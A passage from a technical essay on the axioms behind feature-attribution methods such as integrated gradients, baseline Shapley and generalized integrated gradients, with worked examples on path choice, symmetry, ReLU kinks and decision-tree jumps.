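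The path through a hidden layer is determined by the network and the input's path, whereas the user chooses the path for input features and rarely has a reason to pick one that doubles back. The axiom is therefore reasonable for most attributions to inputs, but it shouldn't rule out conductance. Blur IG is a borderline case because its paths can also double back, so a negative attribution doesn't necessarily mean that the pixel lowers the output.

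### Two related claims

*Attribution in Scale and Space*, which introduced Blur IG, similarly claims that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and affine scale invariance, and it also relies on Friedman's theorem. Affine scale invariance does not rule out loops, because a path with a loop can be stretched to fit any baseline and input. Lundstrom and colleagues used a path that goes once around the unit square and then follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For x₁x₂², the loop contributes −1 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, and the diagonal contributes 1/3 and 2/3. The totals are −2/3 for x₁ and 5/3 for x₂, even though increasing either input never lowers x₁x₂² in the square.

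This claim was meant to justify looking for a method among path methods. If it covers only averages of monotone paths, as Friedman's theorem does, it leaves out Blur IG itself whenever the blur path is not monotone. Adding non-decreasing positivity makes the claim correct, but it still leaves out Blur IG in those cases.

Sundararajan and Najmi's reduction of attribution to cost sharing has a related gap. They wrote the model as one non-decreasing function minus another and treated the attributions of both functions as cost shares. Cost shares must be non-negative, but the reduction assumes only linearity and affine scale invariance, and these axioms don't guarantee non-negative attributions.

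Lundstrom and colleagues gave a single-feature counterexample, A = F(x′) − F(x), which satisfies both axioms but reverses the sign of every change. For F = x, with baseline 0 and input 1, the attribution is −1. If this were the difference between two non-negative cost shares, the second share would have to be positive, but the method never gives a positive amount for a non-decreasing function. The method violates completeness, but the looping path satisfies it and still gives negative shares. Requiring non-decreasing positivity solves this problem because it makes both sets of attributions non-negative.

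The gap affects the two uniqueness claims that Sundararajan and Najmi drew from this reduction, but perhaps less than it first appears. For integrated gradients, the argument from average costs needs positivity only to extend the result beyond polynomials.

For baseline Shapley, the missing positivity can be derived from demand monotonicity, at least for polynomials. If a feature has the same value in the baseline and the input, rescaling it around that value changes neither point but multiplies every term that involves the feature's distance from that value by some factor. Affine scale invariance and linearity then require each such term to have zero attribution, so the unchanged feature receives zero. If the function is non-decreasing in the feature, demand monotonicity keeps the attribution from falling below zero as the feature rises.

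### Paths that may turn back

The four axioms in the 2017 claim (completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance) might still force some kind of path method without non-decreasing positivity. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that a method satisfies these four axioms if and only if it is an average of path methods, monotone or not, whose paths have bounded length.

The bound is there because an average over longer and longer paths may not exist. In their example, the path goes around the unit square 2ᵏ times with probability 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and reverses direction with each successive k. For the function x₁x₂, successive values of k alternately add 1 to the average attribution of x₁ and subtract 1 from it, so the sum does not converge.

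The corresponding statement is true on a grid, because a negative weight on an edge means walking back along it. With two goods, p = 2 stands for one loop and p = 1 for no loops, so p = 1.5 is the average of the two.

No one seems to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture since 2022. However, a short example shows that it fails for smooth models. Take integrated gradients and transfer an extra amount from x₂ to x₁, equal to the mixed derivative at the baseline:

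A₁ = IG₁ + ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ (x′)

A₂ = IG₂ − ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ (x′)

The extra terms cancel in the sum, so completeness holds. Linearity holds because derivatives are linear, and the dummy axiom holds because the mixed derivative is zero if F ignores either feature. The method also depends only on the function, so it satisfies implementation invariance.

Now let F = x₁ tanh(kx₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The partial derivative for x₁ is tanh(kx₂), which always lies between −1 and 1. A path of length L can therefore give x₁ at most L, and the same limit holds for any average of paths no longer than L. But the mixed derivative at (0, 0) is k, so A₁ is greater than k. Since k can be as large as we like, no average of paths with bounded length can match A₁ for every k.

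The example doesn't rule out averages over paths of unlimited length. It also isn't a method anyone should use, because for x₁x₂ it gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5, which violate non-decreasing positivity.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, take the path as given and ask how to divide the change in output along it among the features. At each moment, feature i contributes at the rate ∂F/∂xᵢ × dγᵢ/dt. They assume that a feature's attribution depends continuously on its own rates and on nothing else about the model. From this assumption, completeness, linearity and a version of the dummy axiom for the path, they prove that the attribution must be the integral of these rates, as in every path method.

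The idea is to find a second model in which feature i has the same rates and all other features have rates of zero. The other features receive nothing there, so by completeness feature i receives the whole change in the output, which is the integral of its rates. Feature i must receive the same amount in the original model because its rates are the same in both models.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a second model doesn't always exist if the path crosses itself. On the looping path for x₁x₂, the rates of x₁ add up to −1 when the path returns to (0, 0). If x₂ contributed nothing, the output there would have to be both 0 and −1. The theorem applies to straight lines and other smooth paths that never cross themselves, provided the class of models is rich enough. It determines how to divide the change along such a path, but not which path to choose.

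## Whether the axioms force the straight path

Zhang and colleagues leave open which path to use. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues had tried to settle this with symmetry preservation, which requires equal attributions for interchangeable features that have the same input value and the same baseline value. They claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. This is false as stated. However, in 2025 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn presented four theorems in which other sets of axioms do single out integrated gradients, and Baseline Shapley fails a different condition in each.

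### What symmetry rules out

Suppose two features go from 0 to 1 along the curve (t, t²). For the model x₁x₂, x₁ receives the area under the curve, which is 1/3, and x₂ receives the area above it, which is 2/3. The features are interchangeable in the model and have the same start and end values, so their unequal attributions violate symmetry preservation. The straight line gives each feature 1/2.

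The model x₁x₂ is not enough to rule out every bent path. The path (0, 0) → (1/2, 0) → (1/2, 1) → (1, 1) has equal areas on both sides, so it also gives each feature 1/2. The proof therefore uses a symmetric function that changes only on a stretch of the path where one feature is smaller than the other. On this path, min(x₁x₂, 1/4) rises from 0 to 1/4 while x₂ goes from 0 to 1/2, and is constant on the rest of the path. So x₂ receives 1/4 and x₁ receives nothing, although the features are interchangeable in this function too.

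Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found inconsistencies in the original proof and gave a rigorous version. Suppose two features have equal starting values and equal ending values, and every feature keeps rising or keeps falling along the path. The path then gives the two features equal attributions in every symmetric model if and only if their values stay equal along the whole path.

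This result does not constrain features with different values. In a greyscale picture with a black baseline, for example, pixels of the same brightness have to change together, but pixels of different brightness can follow different schedules. A path that brightens the dark pixels first and the light ones afterwards preserves symmetry but is not straight.

### A path that bends elsewhere

Lerma and Lucas gave a formula for such a path with two features. They intended the path to be monotone, but it isn't always. Between (0, 0) and (1, 3), x₁ first falls to about −0.56 before it rises. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave a simpler example that is monotone:

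γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

If two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, their exponents are equal and they move together, as symmetry preservation requires. Otherwise the path can bend. For example, the path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) is (2t⁴, 3t⁹), so x₂ lags behind. For the model x₁x₂, this path attributes 24/13, or about 1.85, to x₁ and about 4.15 to x₂, while integrated gradients attributes 3 to each. Symmetry preservation doesn't rule out the unequal division, because the input values are different.

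Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger axiom. If two features are interchangeable in the model, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline should swap their attributions. The axiom covers features with different values but still doesn't force a straight line. Their counterexample uses the straight line in all but two cases. From (1, 0) to (2, 1) it goes through (2, 0), and from (0, 1) to (1, 2) it goes through (0, 2). These two paths are mirror images, so swapping the values swaps the attributions.

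Lerma and Lucas think that replacing the straight line with a curve needs some justification. Researchers who have a reason to use a curve can sometimes keep symmetry. *Guided Integrated Gradients* defends its curved path by proving that interchangeable features receive equal attributions if they stay equal along the whole path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which also proposes a curved path, says that other paths keep the axioms of integrated gradients "except possibly Symmetry". Sarpong and Commey still repeat the 2017 claim, listing symmetry preservation among the axioms that single out integrated gradients.

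### Symmetry and scale invariance

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's bent path depends on the units of measurement. Halving the unit of x₁ doubles its input value to 4 and changes the model to x₁x₂/2. The path becomes (4t¹⁶, 3t⁹), and the attribution to x₁ rises from 1.85 to 3.84.

Affine scale invariance rules this out. With this axiom and symmetry preservation, integrated gradients is the only method that uses a single monotone path. The proof has two steps:

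1. Between (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), all features have the same values, so symmetry preservation makes them move together along the diagonal.
2. Changing the unit and zero point of each feature turns any other pair of baseline and input into this one, provided every feature changes. By affine scale invariance, the attributions stay the same, so they are those of the stretched diagonal. The stretched diagonal is the straight line. A feature that doesn't change stays where it is on any monotone path.

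This is more convincing for some data than for others. In a table of incomes and ages, the units are arbitrary and shouldn't affect the result, but the pixels in a picture all share a unit. People often rescale a whole picture from 0–255 to 0–1, but the axiom also covers rescaling one pixel and leaving the others alone. Without that part, the axioms would still allow a path that brightens dark pixels first. One argument for keeping it is that some systems divide each input by its own standard deviation before passing it to the network, and the attributions should not depend on whether the user counts this step as part of the model.

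### Why only one path?

Baseline Shapley satisfies both axioms, but the condition that a method use a single path excludes it, because it averages over n! paths. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), one path along the edges gives all the attribution to x₁ and the other gives it all to x₂. Each path breaks symmetry preservation, but their average gives 1/2 to each variable.

Many other averages over paths also satisfy the axioms. For example, a method could average the attributions from the curve (t, t²) and its mirror image (t², t), scaling both to run from the baseline to the input. For x₁²x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), this method gives 0.65 to x₁, while integrated gradients gives 0.67 and baseline Shapley gives 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that averages over several paths can satisfy all their axioms, and called the choice between integrated gradients and baseline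 Shapley "somewhat subjective" for the minimum of two features.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's reason for using a single path is that it takes less computation. This is a good practical reason when there are thousands of features, but it doesn't show which attribution is right.

The condition also has a consequence that few people would choose as an axiom. If the output rises steeply once two features have both passed a threshold, a single path gives nearly all the credit to the feature that passes last, unless both pass at almost the same time. Baseline Shapley gives each feature about half. The theorem shows which single path to use but doesn't justify using only one.

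### Proportionality

The other three theorems don't assume a path. In one of them, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Baseline Shapley violates proportionality, as it did for (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1).

Sundararajan and Najmi had claimed a similar result in 2020, using dummy and symmetry instead of completeness and non-decreasing positivity. Their argument reduces the problem to cost sharing, where a theorem by Friedman and Moulin rules out every method except the Aumann–Shapley rule. The reduction has a gap, which non-decreasing positivity closes.

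The list doesn't include dummy, because the other axioms imply it. For instance, x₁² doesn't depend on x₂, but it is a combination of functions that do:

x₁² = 3(x₁ + x₂)² − 3(x₁ + 2x₂)² + (x₁ + 3x₂)²

At (1, 1), the three squares are 4, 9 and 16. By affine scale invariance and proportionality, x₂ receives half of the first, two-thirds of the second and three-quarters of the third, or 2, 6 and 12. By linearity, x₂ then receives 3 × 2 − 3 × 6 + 12 = 0 from x₁². Haimanko derives the dummy axiom in a similar way for cost sharing.

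Proportionality is a narrower version of the consistency axiom that economists used for cost sharing in 1982. Consistency also applies when only some of the goods can be added together to work out the cost. For example, a factory's cost may depend on the total number of red and blue cars it makes and, separately, on the number of lorries.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that proportionality doesn't always apply even in cost sharing, for example when investors in a joint project contribute different kinds of things. They add that the axiom seems at first glance more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

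In a model with income and age, adding dollars to years makes no sense, so the axiom by itself rarely applies. But affine scale invariance extends it to weighted sums, such as 0.001 × income + 0.5 × age. In this model, one year of age has the same effect as 500 dollars of income at every input. If the goal is to explain the model, giving the two equal credit seems reasonable.

Still, proportionality is most natural when all features share a unit, and affine scale invariance when they don't. The theorem needs both.

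### Symmetric monotonicity

Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, considered firms whose products share facilities. The way such a firm divides the costs gives product managers an incentive to change how they produce. Young argued that a method should reward efficiency by charging a product less per unit if its marginal cost falls at every level of production. Without assuming additivity, he proved that Aumann–Shapley pricing is the only symmetric method with this property.

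Lundstrom and Razaviyayn adapted this idea to models as symmetric monotonicity. It concerns the attribution per unit, which is a feature's attribution divided by its change from baseline to input:

Aᵢ / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Suppose a model F's slope in feature i is no greater than a model G's slope in feature j everywhere in the box between baseline and input. Symmetric monotonicity then requires that feature i's attribution per unit of change for F be no greater than feature j's for G. F and G can be the same model, and i and j can be the same feature. The axiom also requires that a feature that doesn't change receive zero attribution. Demand monotonicity is a different property, which compares two inputs to the same model instead of comparing slopes with the input fixed.

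Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom because its attribution per unit is the average slope along the line. If one slope never exceeds another along the line, its average can't exceed the other's average. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that, for smooth models, no other method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, dummy and linearity.

The proof moves from simple functions to more complicated ones with matching slopes. For x₁²x₂ at (2, 3) with a baseline of zeros, it takes three steps:

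1. The function x₂³/3 has the value 9 and doesn't depend on x₁. By dummy and completeness, x₂ receives all 9, which is 3 per unit.
2. The slope of x₁x₂² in x₁ is x₂², the same as the slope of x₂³/3 in x₂. So x₁ also receives 3 per unit here, which makes 6 of the total of 18. This leaves 12 for x₂, or 4 per unit.
3. The slope of x₁²x₂ in x₁ is 2x₁x₂, the same as the slope of x₁x₂² in x₂. So x₁ receives 4 per unit, which makes 8 of the total of 12, and x₂ receives the other 4.

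These are the attributions of integrated gradients. The same procedure works for every product of powers, and linearity extends it to all polynomials. For other smooth models, the proof bounds the slope between the slopes of two polynomials, which can be made arbitrarily close to each other. To include networks with kinks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or compare the slopes over small steps.

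Baseline Shapley breaks the axiom at the second step. It divides x₁x₂² equally between the two variables, so x₁ receives 9, or 4.5 per unit. For x₂³/3, it gives x₂ only 3 per unit, although the slope in x₂ is x₂² everywhere, the same as the slope of x₁x₂² in x₁.

Young's argument about incentives doesn't explain why this is a fault. Suppose a lender changes a model so that its slope in age becomes smaller everywhere. The attribution per year of age should not rise, and under baseline Shapley it doesn't. The same is true of every monotone path method that uses the same path for both models, because each one averages the slope with nonnegative weights. The methods differ only when the axiom compares two different features.

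The axiom lets us compare features in different units, even if one slope is per year and the other per dollar. Linearity lets us multiply either model by any constant, so the axiom implies that if two slopes are in the same ratio everywhere, the attributions per unit are in that ratio too, whatever the units are.

The axiom requires a method to weigh the slopes of all features at the same points. With two features, baseline Shapley averages the slope in x₁ over the bottom and top edges of the rectangle, and the slope in x₂ over the left and right edges. Integrated gradients averages both slopes along the diagonal.

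Once the weights are the same for every feature, completeness forces the straight line. Multiplying each slope by its feature's total change and adding the results gives the rate at which F changes in the direction from baseline to input. Completeness requires the weighted average of this rate to equal F(x) − F(x′) for every model. An even average along the straight line meets this requirement. If a method put weight off the line, adding a bump to F there could change the average without changing F(x) or F(x′).

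Of the four theorems, this is probably the best argument for the straight line, because the axiom applies to all models and doesn't refer to paths. But supporters of baseline Shapley can reject the shared weights, because they want to know what happens when one feature changes fully while each of the others is on or off. This requires different points for different features.

### Dividing by exponents

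In the last theorem, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take as axioms linearity and the rule that divides a product of powers among its variables in proportion to their exponents. For baselines other than zero, the powers are of the distances from the baseline. They also require continuity under Taylor approximation, which means that the attributions for a model's Taylor polynomials approach those for the model itself as terms are added.

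Baseline Shapley breaks the exponent rule because it divides each term equally among its features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the rule by counting how often each feature appears in the product. In x₁ × x₁ × x₂, the first feature appears twice.

The continuity axiom is too strong as stated, because integrated gradients violates it. For example, the function 1/(1 + x²) falls from 1 at the baseline 0 to 0.2 at the input 2, so the attribution is −0.8. Its Taylor polynomials around 0 begin with 1 − x² and 1 − x² + x⁴, and their attributions at x = 2 are −4, 12, −52 and so on, which do not converge. The theorem holds for functions whose Taylor series converges over the whole box, such as polynomials and exponentials. For other smooth functions, one could instead use polynomials whose slopes are close to the model's throughout the box, as the proof for symmetric monotonicity does.

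### Do the axioms restate the method?

The table compares the two methods with a general monotone path that doesn't depend on the model:

| Axiom or condition | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley | A general monotone path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-decreasing positivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller slopes in a feature never raise its attribution per unit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
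| Symmetry preservation | Yes | Yes | Only if features with equal values move together |
| Affine scale invariance | Yes | Yes | Only if the path keeps its shape when stretched |
| Demand monotonicity | No | Yes | Not in general |
| Proportionality | Yes | No | Not in general |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Yes | No | Only if straight |
| Division by exponents | Yes | No | Only if straight |
| Single path | Yes | No | Yes |

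The axioms that both methods satisfy are all general requirements. The conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies are more specific, which raises the concern that the argument is circular. Any set of axioms that singles out a method must imply that method, so implying integrated gradients does not by itself make the argument circular. It is circular when someone who doubts the method would have the same reason to doubt an axiom.

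The charge is most serious for the exponent rule. Together with linearity, the rule directly gives the attributions for every polynomial, and continuity only extends them to other functions. Replacing "in proportion to the exponents" with "equally" would give a similar theorem for baseline Shapley, so anyone who prefers the equal split will not be persuaded.

This objection applies less to proportionality. Proportionality also gives the attributions for a family of functions from which all polynomials can be built, but it is the rule of average-cost pricing, which people accept for reasons unrelated to integrated gradients. Symmetric monotonicity doesn't state the attributions for any interaction, and it took a proof to show that only one method satisfies it.

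Sarpong and Commey similarly criticize each of these theorems for fixing the class of methods and the path in advance. Only the theorem about symmetry and scale invariance fixes the path in advance. The other three cover every method that compares an input with a baseline.

Because Friedman and Moulin showed that no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists. They do not claim that their theorems make integrated gradients the best method in general. In their view, the more specific axioms indicate the contexts in which integrated gradients is preferable, and axioms that exclude it may be appropriate in other contexts.

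This is a reasonable position, but it helps only if users can tell whether an axiom suits their problem. They often can with proportionality. For example, a lender whose model adds up several sources of income can decide whether a dollar of rental income should get the same attribution as a dollar of salary. The exponent rule is much harder to judge, because a trained network isn't written as a polynomial, and few users could say what the exponents in its Taylor series mean for their data.

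## Functions with kinks and jumps

Integrated gradients needs partial derivatives along the path, but many networks consist largely of ReLU and max functions, which have kinks where these derivatives don't exist. Decision trees are even less smooth, because their outputs jump.

A path can cross a kink at a single point without a problem, because one point doesn't affect an integral. A path that runs along the kink does cause a problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two features are always equal. At each point, raising x₁ slightly raises the output by the same amount, but lowering x₁ changes nothing, so the output has no single slope with respect to x₁. The same is true for x₂.

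Ties like this can happen in practice. Image networks often use max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. In an evenly coloured area the neighbours are equal, and they stay equal along the straight line from a black image to the actual one.

### What software calculates

Software returns a value for the derivative even at a kink. The neural network libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow set the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021). The researchers trained two networks from the same starting weights to read handwritten digits, with the derivative set to 0 in one and 1 in the other. The choice affected training at 32-bit precision, although in theory it shouldn't.

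In attribution, the choice can decide which feature gets all the credit. One can write max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the input of the ReLU is always 0, so the software treats the ReLU as flat. Only the separate term x₂ has a slope, and x₂ receives everything. Other ways of writing a function give other answers:

| Expression | Function | x₁ receives | x₂ receives |
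|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ | max(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ | max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 0 |
| ½ [x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)] | max(x₁, x₂) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows violate implementation invariance. The last row is worse because the dummy axiom fails as well. The function there is x₁, which has no kink and doesn't depend on x₂, yet x₂ receives all the credit.

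Completeness holds in every row, and it holds in general. If a ReLU's input stays at 0 along part of the path, that input isn't changing, so the ReLU adds nothing to the change in output, whatever slope the software uses at 0. Checking that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) therefore won't reveal the problem.

Setting the derivative at 0 to some other number s doesn't help. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the slopes at 0 must satisfy s + s = 1, so s would have to be 1/2. But ReLU(ReLU(z)) = ReLU(z), which requires s × s = s, so s would have to be 0 or 1.

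### Smooth approximations

Another approach is to round off the kinks and see what happens as the rounding gets tighter. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace every ReLU in a network with the softplus function

s_α(z) = ln(1 + e^(αz)) / α

which gets closer to ReLU as α grows. Its slope is 1/(1 + e^(−αz)), which approaches 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z.

They proved that the attributions for the softplus network approach those for the original network if almost none of the straight line's length lies on kinks. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from (0, 0) to (2, 1), integrated gradients attributes 4/3 to x₁. The softplus version attributes 1.21 with α = 1, 1.30 with α = 2 and 1.33 with α = 5.

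The proof shows that the gradients of the two networks converge except on a set of points with no volume. The slope of a softplus never exceeds 1, so the softplus network's gradients also stay below a fixed bound. The averages along the line therefore converge too. For most inputs, this means that the kinks in a ReLU network do not make its attributions arbitrary.

At a kink, the softplus limit at first seems to work well. A softplus has slope 1/2 at 0 for every α, so the first three expressions in the table give 1/2 to each feature, and the last correctly gives 1 to x₁.

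But the limit still depends on how the network computes the function. For example, ReLU(ReLU(z)) equals ReLU(z). At z = 0, the inner softplus has slope 1/2 and value ln(2)/α, so the outer softplus has slope 1/(1 + e^(−ln 2)) = 2/3. The slope of the whole expression is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, however large α is. If a network computes the maximum as ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂, the limit is 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂. With k nested ReLUs, the limit for x₁ is 1/(k + 1).

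The condition that the path avoid kinks must also cover kinks inside the network that cancel out in its output. For example, the expression ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ always equals x₂, which is smooth, but the softplus limit attributes −1/6 to x₁.

### A random nudge

Economists faced the same problem, because cost functions often have kinks. If a firm always uses the cheapest combination of materials and labour, its costs typically have a kink wherever the cheapest combination changes. Haimanko notes that such cost functions are convex and, in many applications, piecewise linear, meaning they consist of flat pieces. He extended the Aumann–Shapley prices to them using a value that the game theorist Jean-François Mertens defined in 1988.

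The idea is to step slightly off the path before measuring the slope. Let a be the quantities that customers demand, and draw a random number Xᵢ for each good. At the point ta, move each coordinate by a tiny multiple of aᵢXᵢ, so that some goods are slightly ahead on their way to a and others slightly behind. The price of good j is then

pⱼ = E ∫₀¹ DⱼF(ta; aX) dt

where DⱼF(ta; aX) is the slope in good j that remains as the nudge in the direction (a₁X₁, …, aₙXₙ) shrinks to nothing, and E is the average over the random numbers. Where F is smooth, the nudge makes no difference and the formula gives the Aumann–Shapley prices.

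For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), the nudge puts x₁ ahead if X₁ is larger than X₂, so the slopes are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If X₂ is larger, the slopes are 0 and 1. Both cases are equally likely, so each feature receives 1/2. The result doesn't depend on how a network computes the maximum, because the formula uses only the function itself.

Many distributions for the Xᵢ would give 1/2 here. The Mertens mechanism uses the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values much more often than the normal distribution does. It uses this distribution to satisfy the consistency axiom, under which offering a good in two colours must not change its price.

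Suppose the cost is the largest of three quantities, and customers demand 2 units of each good. After the nudge, each good is equally likely to have the largest quantity, so each is charged 2/3, a third of the total cost of 2. Now suppose the first good comes in two colours, with a demand of 1 unit each. The nudge moves its total by X₁ + X₂, and moves the other two goods by 2X₃ and 2X₄. The first good is still charged 2/3 if X₁ + X₂ has the same distribution as 2X₃, which is true of Cauchy variables. If the variables are normal, X₁ + X₂ is less spread out than 2X₃, so the first good has the largest quantity only 30 per cent of the time, and its two colours are charged 0.61 between them. The random walks that connect baseline Shapley with integrated gradients have approximately normal deviations from the diagonal, so they don't settle how to divide the cost at a kink.

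Haimanko proved that only the Mertens mechanism satisfies the axioms of average-cost pricing, with a slightly different form of positivity, on either of two classes of cost functions:

- *Piecewise linear functions* that are continuous and never fall. The proof also extends the result to piecewise linear functions that can fall.
- *Convex functions with non-decreasing marginal costs to scale*. When all quantities grow in proportion, an extra unit of any good never becomes cheaper to produce. The functions must also have bounded slopes.

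With a baseline of zeros, the piecewise linear class covers networks built only from weighted sums, ReLUs and max functions, once the output at the baseline is subtracted. It excludes networks that also use curved functions, such as sigmoid or softmax. The convex class rarely helps, because it excludes even a single unit such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), whose slope in x₂ drops from 0 to −1 as the features grow in proportion and cross the kink. Users can still apply the formula to a network outside both classes, but the theorem doesn't show that the result is the only one compatible with the axioms.

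### Small changes in the input

The random nudge gives an answer exactly on a kink, but the attributions on either side of the kink can still differ greatly. Lundstrom and colleagues asked whether integrated gradients is Lipschitz continuous in the input, meaning that there is a constant K such that moving the input by a distance d never changes an attribution by more than Kd. Earlier researchers had estimated such constants by testing inputs close to a given one.

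For networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no such constant. The example of Lundstrom and colleagues is |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between two features, with baseline (0, 0):

| Input | Output | x₁ receives | x₂ receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 |
| (1, 1), with the random nudge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1.01) | 0.01 | −1 | 1.01 |

However close x₂ is to 1, the attribution to x₁ jumps by 2 when x₂ passes x₁. The model's output barely changes, so instability in the output does not explain the jump.

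Baseline Shapley gives each feature between 0 and 0.01 at all three inputs. Its attributions can't jump unless the model's output does. If moving the input by d changes the output by at most Kd, a marginal contribution changes by at most 2Kd, because it is the difference between two outputs. This is an advantage when users compare explanations of similar inputs.

Lundstrom and colleagues also proved a bound for smooth models. Suppose the slope in feature i never exceeds M in size, the gradient changes by at most Ld when the input moves by d, and the feature's range has width R. The attribution to feature i then changes by at most

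(M + RL/2) × d

The attribution is the feature's distance from the baseline times its average slope. Moving the input by d changes the distance by at most d, which accounts for the M. It also moves the point at time t by td, or d/2 on average, so the average slope changes by at most Ld/2. Since the distance is at most R, this change in slope adds at most LRd/2 to the change in the attribution.

Smoothing a kink therefore replaces the jump with a steep change. For features between 0 and 2, replacing the two ReLUs in |x₁ − x₂| with softplus functions gives a bound of (1 + α)d, which grows without limit as α increases.

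For a single ReLU, the straight line can run along the kink only if the baseline lies on the kink. A baseline of zeros always does if the network has no bias terms, the constants that networks usually add before each ReLU. The gradient of such a network is constant along the line, so integrated gradients equals the gradient times the input, and the attributions can jump wherever the gradient does. Bias terms usually move the kinks away from the baseline, and the attributions then change continuously, though sometimes steeply.

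### Jumps

On a decision tree, the usual integrated gradients formula gives every feature zero, while baseline Shapley still works. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) kept integrated gradients' straight-line path but changed how to integrate along it. They worked at ZestFinance and wanted to explain lending decisions made by systems that combine trees with neural networks.

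Merrill and colleagues' method, GIG, integrates the gradient wherever the output changes smoothly. At each jump, it gives the whole change to the feature whose threshold the path is crossing. They justify this by replacing the jump with steeper and steeper ramps. If the ramps rise only in the direction of that feature, the feature receives all the credit, whatever the angle of the path. Ramps that also slope in other directions would divide the credit differently. But close to a single threshold the output depends on only one feature, so giving credit to another would go against the idea behind the dummy axiom.

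The earlier tree approves a loan if income is at least 30 and savings are at least 10. With baseline (20, 5) and an applicant at (50, 12), income reaches its threshold a third of the way along the line, and savings reach theirs five-sevenths of the way. The output jumps when savings reach their threshold, so savings receive 1 and income receives 0. If the applicant had savings of 30, savings would reach their threshold first and income would receive the 1. More savings would therefore lower the attribution to savings from 1 to 0, so GIG violates demand monotonicity, as integrated gradients does. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2 in both cases.

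With savings of exactly 20, the path crosses both thresholds at the same moment. GIG then uses the Shapley value, with the crossing features as the players. A group's worth is the model's output when its members have just crossed and the others have not, so income and savings receive 1/2 each. Nudging the features randomly would give the same answer on average, since they would then cross one at a time in a random order.

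This step needs 2ᵏ outputs if k features cross together. Merrill and colleagues typically found that at most a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one feature. This share could be much higher for yes-or-no features. Each one that changes moves between 0 and 1, so if the trees split them all at 1/2, the path crosses all their thresholds at once. For a tree model with only such features, GIG is identical to baseline Shapley and takes just as much computation.

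GIG is more distinctive when a model has both jumps and smooth parts. For example, let F equal x₁ if x₂ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 4). The path crosses the threshold a quarter of the way along, where x₁ is 1/2. The output jumps from 0 to 1/2 there, and GIG attributes this jump to x₂. The output then rises smoothly from 1/2 to 2, and GIG attributes this increase of 3/2 to x₁.

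Lenders often need this kind of calculation because they convert each score into a rank so that they can approve a fixed percentage of applicants. The conversion can change the explanation even for a smooth model. When Merrill and colleagues converted the scores of a neural network trained on forest cover data, the vertical distance to water moved from ninth to fifth place among the features.

They also tested GIG on simple artificial data with an extra feature. GIG gave the feature no credit when it was pure noise and all the credit when it was the correct answer itself. These checks are useful, but many methods that satisfy the dummy axiom would pass them, so they provide little evidence about how to divide a jump.

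Merrill and colleagues claim that GIG is the only method that satisfies their axioms, but as written the axioms contradict one another. Their symmetry axiom requires equal attributions for interchangeable features even when the features have different values. For x₁ + x₂, as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (2, 3), symmetry therefore gives each feature 2.5, while completeness, linearity and dummy give 2 and 3. Limiting the axiom to features with equal values removes this contradiction. Even then, the axioms don't justify the choice of a straight-line path, because one of them already assumes a path and requires the attribution to depend only on the model's behaviour near it.

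## What the axioms tell a user about a model

The axioms govern how a method divides the difference between two outputs among the input features. They don't quite address the questions users may have, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant or whether an image network relies on the background. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that methods can satisfy completeness and linearity and still do no better than guessing at such questions.

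### One feature, three models

The problem already appears in models with a single feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 | Output at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2x − 2 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

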